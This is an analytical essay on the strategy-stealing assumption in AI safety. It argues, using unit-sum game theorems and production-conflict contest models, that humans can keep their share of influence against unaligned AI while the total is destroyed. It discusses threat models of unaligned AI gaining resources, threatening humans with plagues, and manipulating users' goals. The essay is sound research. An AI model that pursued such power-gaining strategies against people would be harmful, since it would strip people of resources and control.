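# Does strategy-stealing protect how much people get, or only their share?

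## What the strategy-stealing assumption promises

The strategy-stealing assumption is a claim in AI safety research about competition for influence between people and AI systems that do not share their goals. Roughly, people with capable AI systems on their side can match whatever such a rival does, so they keep about the share of the world's influence they started with. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the claim its usual wording. Others have since used it to think about how much AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, has to achieve. If the assumption is close to the truth, humanity loses only a small share of the future to a few unaligned systems in a world of mostly aligned ones. However, people can keep the same share of the total while the total shrinks.

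In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and humans control the other 99%. One would hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go, in expectation (averaged over possible outcomes), to things humans like. Suppose the humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group acquires influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each of the hundred parties should end up with a hundredth of the resources, which gives humans 99% in total. The idea of copying the AI's strategy in this way comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves the result for games that divide a fixed total.

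The argument depends on one condition, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, whatever an unaligned AI might do to shape the distant future, a group of humans of about the same size can do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence.

The name comes from combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games such as Hex and tic-tac-toe. Suppose the second player in a symmetric game had a strategy that always won. If an extra move never hurts, the first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. In Hex, exactly one player wins, so the players' moves determine who gets the win but can't shrink the total to be won.

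Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI risk for many years, asked in the comments under Christiano's post how people could copy a plan that they could not observe or could not understand. Christiano answered that an aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival had used to find the plan, rather than watch the rival and imitate it, and should arrive at something equally good. Dai thought "strategy matching" would be a better name.

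Flexible influence means resources or power that people can decide later how to use. Humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they need something more like money, while an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can commit everything to paperclips. Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for gathering resources, since an aligned AI can follow the same plan as an unaligned one, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He is less sure about maneuvering in a setting such as a parliament with obscure rules, where a move may favor one set of values and have no equivalent for another.

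"Aligned" has a narrow meaning here. Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants, and in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP he called the same property intent alignment. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it believes the operator likes them is still aligned, even if the operator prefers oranges. So is one that fails to notice that an action has a bad side effect. Intent alignment therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum result. Intent-aligned systems try to serve people, and the strategy-stealing assumption adds that they can gather influence about as well as their competitors.

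### Share, total and amount

Christiano's example is in percentages. Turning a percentage into a quantity takes one more number:

amount = share × total

A group's share is the fraction of all influence or resources it holds, the total is the quantity there is to divide, and the amount is what the group ends up with. A group with a 99% share of a total of 100 has 99. If the total falls to 20, the same share gives the group 19.8, slightly less than a 20% share of the original total.

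The assumption covers people's share of the total but not the size of the total. Suppose 99 human groups and one AI start with equal shares of a total of 100. If the AI's strategy doesn't reduce the total, the human groups can match it and end up with 99 between them. If all hundred groups use a strategy that reduces the total to 20, each ends up with 0.2. The assumption is still satisfied, because each human group has captured as much influence as the AI.

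The strategy-stealing assumption is also about influence rather than welfare. To draw conclusions from it about how well people will live, we have to make two more assumptions. The first is that value is proportional to influence, so that 99% of the influence brings 99% of the possible value. The second is that people can keep up with their rivals without ruining what they wanted the influence for.

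That last premise is weaker than it looks, and some of the best illustrations are in Christiano's own list of eleven ways the assumption could fail. Humans are fragile, so an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten them with an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems they rely on. The AI may have less to fear in return, although machines depend on complicated infrastructure, so humans could instead have the advantage. An extreme defence would be to put humans into cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this is workable and almost certainly won't be necessary, but that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was. Persuasion raises a similar problem. If an aligned AI takes its goals from whatever its user wants, a rival can attack it by changing what the user wants, and the user's safest course is to stop talking with other people except under tight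 controls. These defences would protect the human share of flexible influence, but people in storage could do almost nothing with it until they were revived.

Dai suggested cases in which the copied strategy itself does the harm. An unaligned AI might use up resources that matter for human purposes to get others that serve its own. An aligned AI that did the same would keep its people competitive, but they might not work out what they had wanted until it was gone. Dai withdrew this example while posting it, because Christiano had described the approach as an interim one that would end before anyone reached most of the universe's resources, perhaps within a thousand years. That answer works better for galaxies than for anything that exists only on Earth.

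Dai's other example was an AI whose best method of gaining resources involves running large numbers of suffering minds as part of its computations. Humans who copied this method would keep their full share of a much worse world, while humans who refused would fall behind. Dai added that a rival might choose such a method to stop others from copying it. Christiano replied only to this last point, saying he was not sure whether it was possible.

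### Why the total drops out of Christiano's argument

Most of the eleven failures would reduce the human share. Christiano considers a failure of alignment the most important. If people can build smart AIs but not aligned ones, they may be unable to use AI to gather flexible influence. Another failure is that people care about things besides the far future. Suppose the AI spends its whole 1% on influencing the future while humans spend only a tenth of their 99%. The AI then accounts for about 9% of what anyone spends on the future, and Christiano would not be surprised if it finished with around 10% of the influence. He can focus on the share because he has already given reasons to think that the total needs no separate attention.

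He starts from a model he calls crude, in which the long-term outcome depends on how much influence different preferences have and on which outcomes are achievable.

He expects groups of agents with diverse preferences to approach efficient outcomes eventually. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. At an inefficient outcome, then, some change would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Usually there is one that every party would welcome, so they have a motive to make it. Wars and wasteful races are inefficient in this sense, and on this view the parties should sooner or later find a bargain that avoids the waste. Their relative influence then decides which efficient outcome they settle on.

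Christiano argues that present decisions barely affect what is achievable. Long-term possibilities depend mostly on facts about distant stars, which nobody can yet influence. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but astronomical events happen over "millions of millennia", while human decisions shift the timetable by decades. As a rough illustration, fifty years out of a billion is one part in twenty million.

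If both premises hold, the total is close to a constant, and the share determines the amount. Christiano admits three exceptions. The first is the gain from faster colonisation, which he reckons is tiny. The second is extinction, which he names as the other main way for present decisions to change the long run, and which is easy to recognise as a separate danger. The third is bargaining failure, where the parties end up with an outcome they all like less than some deal they could have made. Because of it, he says, the move toward efficiency is "not obvious". This exception is harder to set aside than the other two, because he doesn't estimate its size and nothing in his argument keeps it small.

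The premise about the stars seems the more secure of the two, but it concerns a quantity made up almost entirely of other solar systems. Life on Earth could get far worse over the next century without measurably changing that quantity. I think Christiano would accept this, since the simplest approximation he proposes for people's other preferences is to consider only the part of them that is about the long term. The premise therefore offers little reassurance to a reader whose concern is the people alive now.

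Efficiency is a weaker condition than a fixed total. Suppose two parties can reach an outcome worth 99 to one and 1 to the other, or an outcome worth 60 and 20, and no available change from either outcome would make both better off. Both outcomes are efficient, but their total values are 100 and 80. If the parties only reach an efficient bargain eventually, they also don't recover what they wasted before it.

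Christiano does not offer any of this as a proof. He writes that there is no clean argument for strategy-stealing, and he concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, so long as people then examine the possible failures. What he wants from it is a lower target for alignment research. Developers would need to build AI that lets people compete, and could leave the question of what is ultimately good for later. (He also expects that in practice a large majority could simply stop a minority from doing something bad.)

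Readers were more doubtful. In a poll attached to the post, 23 people gave their probability that the assumption is a good enough approximation to act as if it were true. The median was 28%, and only four people went above 50%. The poll is weak evidence about the total in particular, because the respondents were forum readers who chose to answer and the poll had no question about which failure they had in mind.

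### What the commenters noticed

Dai raised the gap between influence and outcomes in 2019, in the comments under Christiano's post. Dai took the working claim to be that strategy-stealing is a good goal to pursue, which depends both on whether people can make the assumption true and on whether they can then get most of what they "really" want by acting on it. Christiano replied that he had meant the assumption as something to grant for the sake of argument, as in "Under a strategy-stealing assumption, this AI would result in an OK outcome."

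Dai objected to the end of that sentence because the definition covers only a similar amount of flexible influence. Concluding that the outcome will be OK also requires assuming that, given the universe and human values, similar influence is enough to produce an OK outcome. Dai thought that people, sometimes including Dai, were "equivocating back and forth" between the narrow meaning and the stronger one, and suggested having two terms. The exchange ends there, without a reply from Christiano.

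Dai's example of how influence can fail to secure a good outcome concerns timing. Some very important decisions may need to be made before a civilisation has done a certain amount of computation, rather than by a certain date. A civilisation that devotes its computation to a race for resources, planning to decide later how to use them, could win its full share but find that the best options were no longer available. The researcher Lukas Finnveden doubted that ordinary computation would have this effect. Finnveden thought that working out better hardware cooling during the race should be harmless, and that the trouble would come from learning things that bear on bargaining with agents in other worlds. But Finnveden also allowed that AIs might learn such things by bargaining with each other on Earth.

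In a brief reply to the efficiency premise, Dai wrote that expecting diverse agents to reach efficient outcomes amounts to assuming they will eventually find it easy to coordinate, and that they might not, especially on a cosmic scale. Dai cited the economist Robin Hanson's view that governance is hard, but was unsure whether coordination would turn out to be easy or hard. The objection is a good one, because parties who would all prefer some change have a motive to bring it about but may still fail to agree on terms or to trust each other to keep them.

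Elsewhere in the post, Christiano asks whether humans could pool their resources as efficiently as a bloc of AIs with simple, explicit goals. He suggests that they could hold lotteries to concentrate influence, divide what a coalition produces and negotiate later over its use, or give members votes that overrule certain uses. He adds that many of these procedures work much better among people who have similar preferences or some trust that the others will cooperate. So they mainly address disunity among humans. The efficiency premise also requires bargains between humans and unaligned AIs, where such trust is likely to be scarcest.

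Rohin Shah, summarising the post for a newsletter, made unity an explicit condition. Shah thought that humans who have solved alignment and hold 99% of the resources will probably keep at least 99% if they "aren't infighting amongst each other". This forecast, too, is about the human share of resources. The condition is also in tension with the copying recipe, in which 99 human groups each behave as the unaligned AI does, toward one another as well as toward the AI.

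In a later comment, Finnveden sorted Christiano's failures by cause. One cause was that Taylor's argument needs zero-sum games, in which any gain for one player is a loss for the others. The real world isn't zero-sum. A party can threaten to destroy value as a bargaining tool, and a party that wants others to have less can try to reduce the total. Finnveden's remaining case, which requires no malice, concerns public goods, such as a low risk of extinction, that benefit everyone no matter who provides them. A group that expects 1% of the future would lose only a hundredth of what a catastrophe would destroy, and it benefits from the caution of larger groups anyway. It therefore has little reason to contribute, and it can use the resources it saves to grow.

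Finnveden treated the public-goods case as a way for small groups to finish with more than their fraction, which makes it a failure by the assumption's own standard. But without the zero-sum condition, it is also possible for every group to match every other and keep exactly its fraction while all of them end up with less. The list does not separate out this possibility.

### Power as a relative quantity

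*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, a response to Christiano's post, explicitly treats power as a share. It defines power roughly as flexible influence over the future, gives humanity 100% of it at the start, and asks how that could fall to zero. Humanity might hand some power to an AI system by mistake and be unable to get it back. For humanity to lose the rest, the AI would have to increase its power faster than humans increase theirs, because "power is relative".

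In one illustration, a hedge fund with a million dollars accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor and fears that the competitor will grow faster. So it splits its remaining $900,000 into nine funds of $100,000, each running the same sorts of strategies as the competitor. By symmetry, all ten should earn about the same returns in expectation, so the original owner keeps at least 90% of the wealth.

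Now suppose the competitor's strategy is bad for the market as a whole, and ten funds running it together lose 80% of their money. The million dollars becomes $200,000. The nine funds still hold 90% of it, or $180,000, so the argument's conclusion holds, but their owner has lost $720,000.

Another of the essay's examples shows the opposite. An investor with $100 gives $50 to a rival firm that triples its money every year, while the investor only doubles the remaining $50. Eventually the rival controls practically all the wealth, which the author sees as the danger that strategy-stealing averts. After ten years the investor's share has fallen to about 1.7%, but their $50 has grown to $51,200. This is a thousandfold gain if the investor can use the money to buy things, but a disaster if money is useful only for outbidding the rival.

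*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats a share of power as an equal share of value. Keeping half the power is "half as good as having all of the power", because humanity could then achieve half of the future's potential value. Likewise, humanity loses only 10% if a paperclip-making AI receives 10% of the power and spends it on paperclips. The obstacles discussed at most length, that people may not understand a rival's strategy or may be unable to carry it out, threaten humanity's share of power. The paper treats the potential value as fixed throughout, as Christiano's post does, but without his argument about efficient bargains and distant stars. A fixed total is a fair simplification for an AI that turns its tenth into paperclips and stops there. If the AI keeps competing, it still takes no more than 10% from the human share, but the loss to people also depends on how much the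 competition uses up.

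## A theorem about dividing a fixed total

Christiano applies a theorem by Jessica Taylor to his 99 human groups. Its proof is only a few lines long and uses the fixed total in just one step, so it is easy to remove that condition and see how much of the result still holds.

### Taylor's unit-sum games

The game has n players, and each chooses one action from the same list. The payoffs may also depend on some fact about the world, X, that the players don't know. Player i receives a payoff sᵢ, which depends on X and on everyone's actions. Two conditions hold whatever X is and whatever the players do:

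sᵢ ≥ 0 for every player

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = 1

The second condition gives unit-sum games their name.

An earlier post by Taylor, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf*, gives an example of what X might be. The sun will turn either green or blue in ten years, and people cannot agree on the odds. They have to buy solar panels that absorb one color or the other. An AI that buys panels for an undecided user could copy the market. If 60% of all panels bought absorb green, the AI spends 60% of the user's budget on green panels and 40% on blue ones. The user then generates the same percentage of the world's energy under either sun. A user with definite beliefs about the sun could do better, but this one is no worse off than before relative to other people. Taylor thought the same method would work for disagreements about which times matter most and which parts of the universe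 are best to colonize.

Suppose people buy 100 panels, 60 green and 40 blue, and the user owns a tenth of each kind. Under a green sun, the 60 green panels work, and the user owns 6 of them. Under a blue sun, the 40 blue panels work, and the user owns 4, which is still a tenth but produces a third less energy. In a unit-sum game both outcomes count as 0.1, because the payoffs must add up to one for every value of X, so X can change how the total is divided but not how large it is.

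Taylor worked with percentages, reasoning that humans should get roughly the same percentage of the universe's resources as they hold of power when colonisation begins, unless something like a severe nuclear winter prevents everyone from colonising space. The two most important questions are then whether anyone can colonise space and who holds the power. Taylor set aside the first, along with the short-term effects of AI, expecting both to be easier to solve after thinking about power. The two questions leave out a future in which people colonise space but waste much of what they find there.

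Taylor's theorems are about symmetric games, in which two players who trade actions also trade payoffs, and nobody else's payoff changes. The formula in Taylor's post is slightly different, because it moves the players one way and their actions the other. Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, points out the same mistake in a 1986 paper by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin. He proves that with three or more players, the faulty condition holds only in games where all players always get identical payoffs. In a unit-sum game, everyone would then receive 1/n whatever they did, so the theorems would be trivial. Taylor's proofs still work with the correct definition.

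A coalition is a set of players who choose their actions together. Its policy is a probability distribution over their joint actions, so the members can coordinate and randomise.

Taylor's Theorem 1 shows how badly a minority can do. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 100, and those who name the most popular number split the total. A coalition of 51 can secretly draw a number at random and all name it. Their number is always the most popular, and each outsider has a 1% chance of naming it too. The 51 can therefore expect at least 99% of the total, and a long enough list of numbers would bring that as close to 100% as they liked. So no policy can guarantee a minority a reasonable share in every symmetric unit-sum game.

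### The copying recipe

Theorem 2 applies to a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than one. Given the other players' policies, the coalition has a policy that earns it at least (k−1)/k of the total on average, whatever X is. For example, with k = 100, a coalition of 99 out of 100 players can get at least 99% of the total on average.

In that case the proof has four steps.

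1. The one remaining player, the rival, has some policy, such as building factories with probability 70% and buying land with probability 30%.
2. Each of the 99 coalition members draws an action from the same distribution, independently of the others.
3. Pick any member and compare them with the rival. Every combination of draws is exactly as likely as the combination in which these two have traded actions. By symmetry, trading actions means trading payoffs, so the member and the rival have the same payoff on average.
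4. This is true of each member, so all 100 players have the same expected payoff. The payoffs add up to one, so each player expects 1/100 and the coalition expects 99/100.

The argument works for every value of X, so nobody has to guess what color the sun will be.

The members must draw separately. Suppose 99 members and one rival each choose red or blue, and the players with the rarer color split the whole total. If everyone chooses the same color, they all split it equally. The rival chooses by tossing a coin. If the 99 all follow a single coin toss, the rival has the other color half the time and takes everything, so it averages 50.5% of the total. If each of the 99 tosses their own coin, the rival's average falls to 1%.

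Against a larger rival, the coalition copies the rival's strategy in groups of the rival's size. If the rival has 20 members, the other 80 players form four groups of 20, and each group draws a joint plan from the rival's distribution. The five groups are then equivalent, so each expects a fifth of the total. Several separate rivals count as one for this purpose. Members only need to coordinate within their own group, and only as well as the rival's members do. This matters because Taylor thought it implausible that a large coalition could keep a shared random number secret, as Theorem 1 requires, since a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse.

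Usually the numbers don't divide so neatly. Against a rival of 15, the other 85 players can form five groups of 15, with 10 players left over. Taylor lets these leftover players do anything. If r is what each group of 15 expects, and ℓ is what the leftover players expect between them, then

6r + ℓ = 1

Since ℓ can't be negative, r is at most 1/6. The coalition gets the rest, which is at least 5/6, or about 83%. That minimum is slightly less than the coalition's 85% share of the players.

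### The same proof without a fixed total

Only the last step of the proof uses the fixed total. Taylor didn't consider what happens without it, but the argument extends easily. Keep the symmetry and the non-negative payoffs, but let the payoffs be amounts that can add up to anything. The first three steps need only symmetry, so they still work. Each of the coalition's k−1 groups expects the same amount as the rival, and the leftover players can't get less than nothing. Therefore

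coalition's expected amount ≥ (k−1) × rival's expected amount

With 99 humans and one AI there are no leftover players, and the humans together expect exactly 99 times as much as the AI, so they keep their 99% of the expected total. But the proof no longer establishes how large that total is, and the humans expect nothing if the AI expects nothing.

In some games, copying the AI causes nearly all of the humans' loss. Consider a game with 100 players, one AI and 99 humans, who each choose to be careful or careless. The total equals the number of careful players, and everyone gets an equal part of it. If only the AI is careless, the total is 99 and the humans get 98.01. If the humans copy the AI, the total is zero. By staying careful, they would have kept the same 99% share and lost only 0.99 compared with a game in which the AI was careful too.

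The humans in that game had a better option than copying, but in some games they don't. Suppose a single careless player can reduce the total to zero. The game is still symmetric and no payoff is ever negative, but if the AI is careless, the humans get nothing whatever they do. So symmetry and non-negative payoffs can't guarantee the humans more than zero, however large the majority is. A guarantee would need a further assumption about what a rival can destroy or what it wants. The AI has no motive to be careless in either of these games, but in a contest for resources it might have a motive to spend in ways that lower the total, because that spending can also raise its own share.

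Taylor's payoffs could be either fractions of whatever total results or absolute amounts. Fractions always add up to one, so if the payoffs are fractions, the unit-sum condition assumes almost nothing about the world, and the theorem applies whether the world ends up ruined or rich. If the payoffs are amounts, the condition means that the players cannot create or destroy value. Christiano's premises about distant stars and efficient bargains can be read as an argument that this is nearly true in the long run.

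On the first reading, a coalition with a good average share may still get a disappointing amount. For example, a coalition might get everything in a world with a total of 1, and half of everything in an equally likely world with a total of 99. Its average share is 75%, but its expected amount is 25.25 out of an expected total of 50, barely more than half. The copying recipe doesn't have this problem, since each group matches the rival on average in both shares and amounts.

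### When the leftover players lose

If payoffs can be negative, the inequality between the coalition's amount and the rival's can fail when some players are left over, because those players may lose more than the copying groups gain. The inequality still holds when nobody is left over. For example, if the AI loses 2, then 99 humans who copy it expect to lose 2 each.

An early comment under Taylor's post suggested that Theorem 2 might be weaker than it seems. Subtracting 1/n from every payoff turns a unit-sum game into a zero-sum game, so the theorem seems to reduce to the claim that a majority can always avoid losing a symmetric zero-sum game. Taylor agreed that it was unsurprising for a coalition to get a fraction proportional to its size. However, a majority can lose such a game, as Stuart Armstrong showed with an example.

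Five players each choose red or blue. The players with the less common color win. Each of the others pays 1, and the winners divide the money equally. Two of the players form a coalition and choose one red and one blue. The other three can talk to each other and see the pair's choices before making their own. If all three choose blue, there are four blues and one red. The three lose 1 each, and the pair gains 3 overall, because its blue loses 1 and its red wins 4. If two choose blue and one chooses red, there are three blues and two reds. The trio's two blues lose 1 each and its red wins 1.5, so the trio loses 0.5 overall and the pair gains 0.5. The remaining options are the same with the colors exchanged, so the best the three can do is a combined loss of 0.5.

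They achieve this by following the copying recipe. Two of the three choose red and blue, as the pair did, and also gain 0.5 between them. Whichever color the remaining player picks becomes the more common one, so that player loses 1, and the trio ends up with −0.5.

Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into one of Taylor's games, with nonnegative payoffs that add up to one. The trio's combined payoff becomes (−0.5 + 3) / 5 = 0.5, so three fifths of the players get exactly half the total. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which guarantees the trio only a half because three fifths is between 1/2 and 2/3.

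Armstrong extended the example to coalitions of other sizes by allowing as many colors as the smaller coalition has members. The majority can then get no more than Theorem 2 guarantees, so no stronger guarantee holds for all symmetric unit-sum games. The figures for 100 players are as follows.

| Rival's players | Majority's players | Share guaranteed to the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99% |
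| 15 | 85 | 83.3% |
| 26 | 74 | 66.7% |
| 34 | 66 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 50% |

So the theorem doesn't always guarantee the majority a proportional share, even when the total is fixed. The majority loses nothing in Christiano's example, where the rival has 1% of the resources, and it falls only slightly short against any small rival. The shortfall becomes serious when unaligned AI holds a quarter or more of the resources.

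The shortfall comes from the leftover players, not from being in the majority. As one reader noted, in a seven-player version of the color game a coalition of four beats a coalition of three, because the four can split evenly between red and blue and the three can't. The color game is also unusual in that players do worse when they do what others do. In many real activities, a group two thirds the size of its rival could use the same strategy on a smaller scale and expect about two thirds of the return. If the leftover players could do this, the majority would get its full proportional share.

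Armstrong observed that two members of the trio could form a second pair, choose red and blue, and keep their winnings, leaving the fifth player to bear the whole loss. Theorem 2 concerns a coalition's total, so people who relied on it would need some way to compensate whoever was left over.

### Knowing what to copy

Taylor considered Theorem 2 good news if most powerful AI systems turn out to be aligned, but added two caveats. The first is that the coalition has to know something about its rival's policy to copy it, and the proof assumes that it knows the exact probabilities. Suppose the AI knows what color the sun will be and buys its solar panels accordingly, while humans know only that it is equally likely to buy green or blue. If humans buy half of each, half of their panels will be useless, while all of the AI's will work. If they can see what the AI is actually buying, they can match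 it without knowing the reason. Christiano's suggestion that aligned AI could find the plan by the same procedure as its rival is one way around this problem, but it isn't part of the theorem.

The second caveat is that the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, such as its location. In the theorem, all players choose from the same list of actions, and each action means the same thing for everyone. Taylor suggested thinking of the actions as "ways of turning one's context into a resource-gathering strategy". But it is not obvious how to interpret another agent's behavior this way in order to copy it, and Taylor left this for further thought.

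A game that a reader proposed to Armstrong shows the difficulty. Five people each name a partner, and anyone who isn't in a mutual pair has to pay the others. Two players who name each other will beat the remaining three. If players 1 and 2 name each other, player 3 gains nothing by copying player 1 and naming player 2. The strategy worth copying is to find someone who will name you back, which requires a willing partner. Because the game's actions refer to particular people, it isn't symmetric in Taylor's sense, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

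Against a single rival, people can protect their share without knowing its policy. Ham cites the mathematician John Nash's 1951 result that every symmetric game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium that stays the same when the players change places. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by being the only one to change strategy. *Synchronous vs. asynchronous coalitions in multiplayer games, with applications to guts poker* (2024) starts from such an equilibrium to study one player against a coalition of all the others. In a symmetric zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff at the equilibrium is zero, which corresponds to 1/n in a unit-sum game. So if 99 people each play the equilibrium strategy, the AI can't expect more than 1% whatever it does. But they need to know the game well enough to work out the equilibrium, including X or at least the odds on it. Taylor's recipe requires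 them to know the rival's policy instead.

The equilibrium method also relies on the fixed total. In a unit-sum game, whatever the AI doesn't get goes to somebody else, so holding it to 1% secures the other 99% for people. If the total can change, the AI still can't raise its own expected payoff by leaving the equilibrium, but it may be able to lower everyone else's.

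## A contest in which everyone keeps their share and the total is burned

A contest is a game in which players spend resources to enlarge their share, and the spending reduces the total. These players gain something by leaving less for everyone, unlike the careless players in the last section.

A contest with Christiano's numbers has 100 players, each with one unit of resources. One is an unaligned AI and the other 99 are groups of people. Each player splits its unit between producing, which adds to a common pool, and grabbing, which adds nothing to the pool but brings the player a larger part of it. Grabbing might mean lobbying, lawsuits or weapons. Shares are proportional to grabbing, so if player i grabs gᵢ and all 100 players together grab G, then

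total = 100 − G

amount for player i = (gᵢ / G) × (100 − G)

This is a simple case of a model economists use to study production and conflict. Hausken solved it for any number of players in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (2005).

### One hundred players on their own

Multiplying out the second formula gives

amount for player i = 100 × gᵢ / G − gᵢ

So each unit of grabbing costs the player one unit and buys a larger fraction of 100. Let H be the amount that the other 99 players grab, so that G = gᵢ + H. A little more grabbing then raises the first term at the rate 100H / G². The player should keep increasing gᵢ until this rate has fallen to 1, the cost of grabbing, which happens when

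G² = 100H

In an equilibrium where all players grab the same amount g, G is 100g and H is 99g. The condition becomes 10,000g² = 9,900g, so g = 0.99.

Each player spends 99% of its unit on grabbing, and the total falls from 100 to 1. The 99 human groups hold 99% of what remains, or 0.99. If nobody had grabbed, the human groups would have produced and kept 99. The strategy-stealing assumption holds here, since every human group does exactly as well as the AI.

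No group can do better by holding back alone. If one group halves its grabbing while the others don't change theirs, the total rises to about 1.5, but that group's own amount falls from 0.01 to 0.0075. If it stops grabbing altogether, it gets nothing.

The AI causes almost none of the loss. Without it, 99 human groups with 99 units would still grab until only one unit was left, so they would have 1 instead of 0.99. In this model, when each player starts with one unit, the total left is always 1 however many players there are. Each added player brings one unit, and the extra grabbing uses up exactly one unit. Hausken describes the same pattern for a single player: as the number of players grows, each one's fighting rises toward a constant and its payoff falls in proportion to 1/n.

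If the 100 units stay fixed and there are n equal, independent players, 100/n units survive. Two players leave 50, ten leave 10 and a hundred leave 1. This is a problem for the copying recipe, in which the majority splits into groups the size of its rival. A smaller rival means more groups, which leaves less to divide if the groups act independently.

The multiplied-out formula is also the payoff in an earlier model, the economist Gordon Tullock's rent-seeking contest. Rent-seeking is spending effort to get a larger part of existing wealth, for example by lobbying for a monopoly. Tullock's players compete for a prize of fixed value, and each player's payoff is its share of the prize minus what it spent. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that a share in Tullock's formula can be either a fraction of the prize or a probability of winning all of it. If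 100 equal players compete for a prize of 100, they spend 99 in total. Tullock's prize stays the same size when players join, so each player's payoff is inversely proportional to the square of the number of players. Hausken shows that in the production model the payoff is inversely proportional to just the number of players, because newcomers also produce.

### Copying an all-out grab

If the AI puts its whole unit into grabbing and the 99 human groups copy it, nobody produces anything, so people keep a 99% share of a total that is now zero.

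A group that cared only about its own amount would grab less. If one group cut its grabbing to half a unit, the total would rise from zero to 0.5, and that group would get about 0.0025 instead of nothing. Each of the other groups would get about 0.005, twice as much, without giving up anything. In this model, a group that grabs more than the others always gets more than they do, as long as there is anything to divide.

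The concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy, used in biology and economics, fits the second kind of success. Once everyone uses such a strategy, it does at least as well as any rare alternative. *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests* (Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov, 2003) found that evolutionarily stable behavior in Tullock's contest differs from the Nash equilibrium and may use up more than the prize is worth. By contrast, *Is it really overdissipation?* (Leininger) points out that a finite number of players can't use up the whole prize in a Nash equilibrium where nobody randomises. In the 100-player model, the Nash equilibrium leaves one unit, and the evolutionarily stable strategy is to grab with everything. Copying an all-out grab therefore gives the result we would expect if players had long been rewarded for doing better than their neighbors.

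Players who care about how their payoff compares with others' can also do well in absolute terms, which might make this concern hard to get rid of. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997) studied symmetric games in which some players want only to maximise their own payoff, while others also want a high payoff compared with the average. They looked for conditions under which the second type earns more money. One of their theorems covers games where an increase in one player's action makes an increase in another's more worthwhile, as can happen in an arms race. If only one player in such a game cares about relative payoff, and that player's equilibrium action differs from the others', that player earns strictly more than each of them.

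The reasoning for two players is a strategy-stealing argument. If the rank-conscious player were earning less than the other, in these games it could copy the other's action and improve both its payoff and its rank, so the original situation would not be an equilibrium. Koçkesen and colleagues prove related results for some games where the actions work against each other, including standard models of competing firms. But they compare players within the same game. A player can earn more than everyone else and still earn less than it would have if nobody had cared about rank.

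### People acting as one bloc

Suppose the 99 human groups pool their resources and choose a single amount h to grab, while the AI still uses its whole unit to grab. The groups' share is h / (h + 1) and the total is 99 − h. Their best reply still satisfies G² = 100H, where G is all grabbing and H is grabbing by everyone else. H is now just the AI's 1 unit, so G is 10 and h is 9. People get 90% of a total of 90, or 81, and the AI gets the other 9.

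| Units people grab | Human share | Total | Human amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 98 | 49 |
| 4 | 80% | 95 | 76 |
| 9 | 90% | 90 | 81 |
| 19 | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| 49 | 98% | 50 | 49 |
| 99 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

People can keep their 99% share only by grabbing with everything they own. That leaves them with exactly as much as they would get by not resisting at all, which is the least any policy gives them. The policy that gets them the most lets the AI turn 1% of the resources into 10% of the total. By Christiano's definition, strategy-stealing fails here, because the AI gains influence at a rate that people don't match. But people end up with 81 units, about eighty times what the 99 independent groups got while keeping their full share.

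The AI's best reply to the bloc is also to spend everything it has on grabbing. When humans spend 9 units on grabbing, the AI would spend 21 if it had them, but it has only one. So neither side can gain by changing its choice, and these numbers match the general formulas in a set of lecture notes, *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*. The bloc also doesn't need to predict what the AI will do, because spending 9 units on grabbing guarantees the bloc at least 81 whatever the AI does with its one unit.

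The benefit of unity disappears quickly when the bloc breaks up. If people form two equal blocs that act independently, their equilibrium share rises from 90% to 98%, but the total falls to 49 and the amount they hold falls to 48. With ten blocs, people hold 98.9% of a total of 9.9, or 9.8.

The members of a bloc have to avoid fighting one another, too. Hausken also solved a version with two groups, whose members fight the other group for a larger part of the pool and fight one another over their own group's part. Each member's payoff still falls in proportion to the size of the groups. If a human bloc beat back the AI and then fought over the 81 units, it would not keep much of them.

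If nobody grabbed and both sides kept what they produced, people would have 99 units and the AI would have 1. The AI has no reason to accept this, since it gets 9 from the contest. It might accept a deal in which nobody grabs and it receives at least 9 of the 100 units. People should accept any deal that leaves them at least 81. So both sides would gain from a deal that gave people between 81 and 91. Christiano's efficiency premise relies on this sort of bargain. It would recover all of the waste, but people would still end up with 8 to 18 units less than they produced, because the AI could start a fight.

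Such a deal would also need enforcement. *Contest Models of War* explains that mutual restraint isn't stable in this kind of contest, because even a tiny effort wins practically the whole prize against an opponent who spends nothing. The notes leave open how to enforce a peace agreement.

### Why the weaker side gains share

Economists knew long before the debate about AI that a small contestant can gain on a large one. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller combatants often improve their position, though one might expect the strong to grow stronger. His explanation was that the poorer side has reason to put relatively more of its resources into fighting. He thought the paradox helped to explain why politics redistributes income from rich to poor. Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith later took up the same idea in a chapter of a handbook on experimental economics,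 also titled *The Paradox of Power*.

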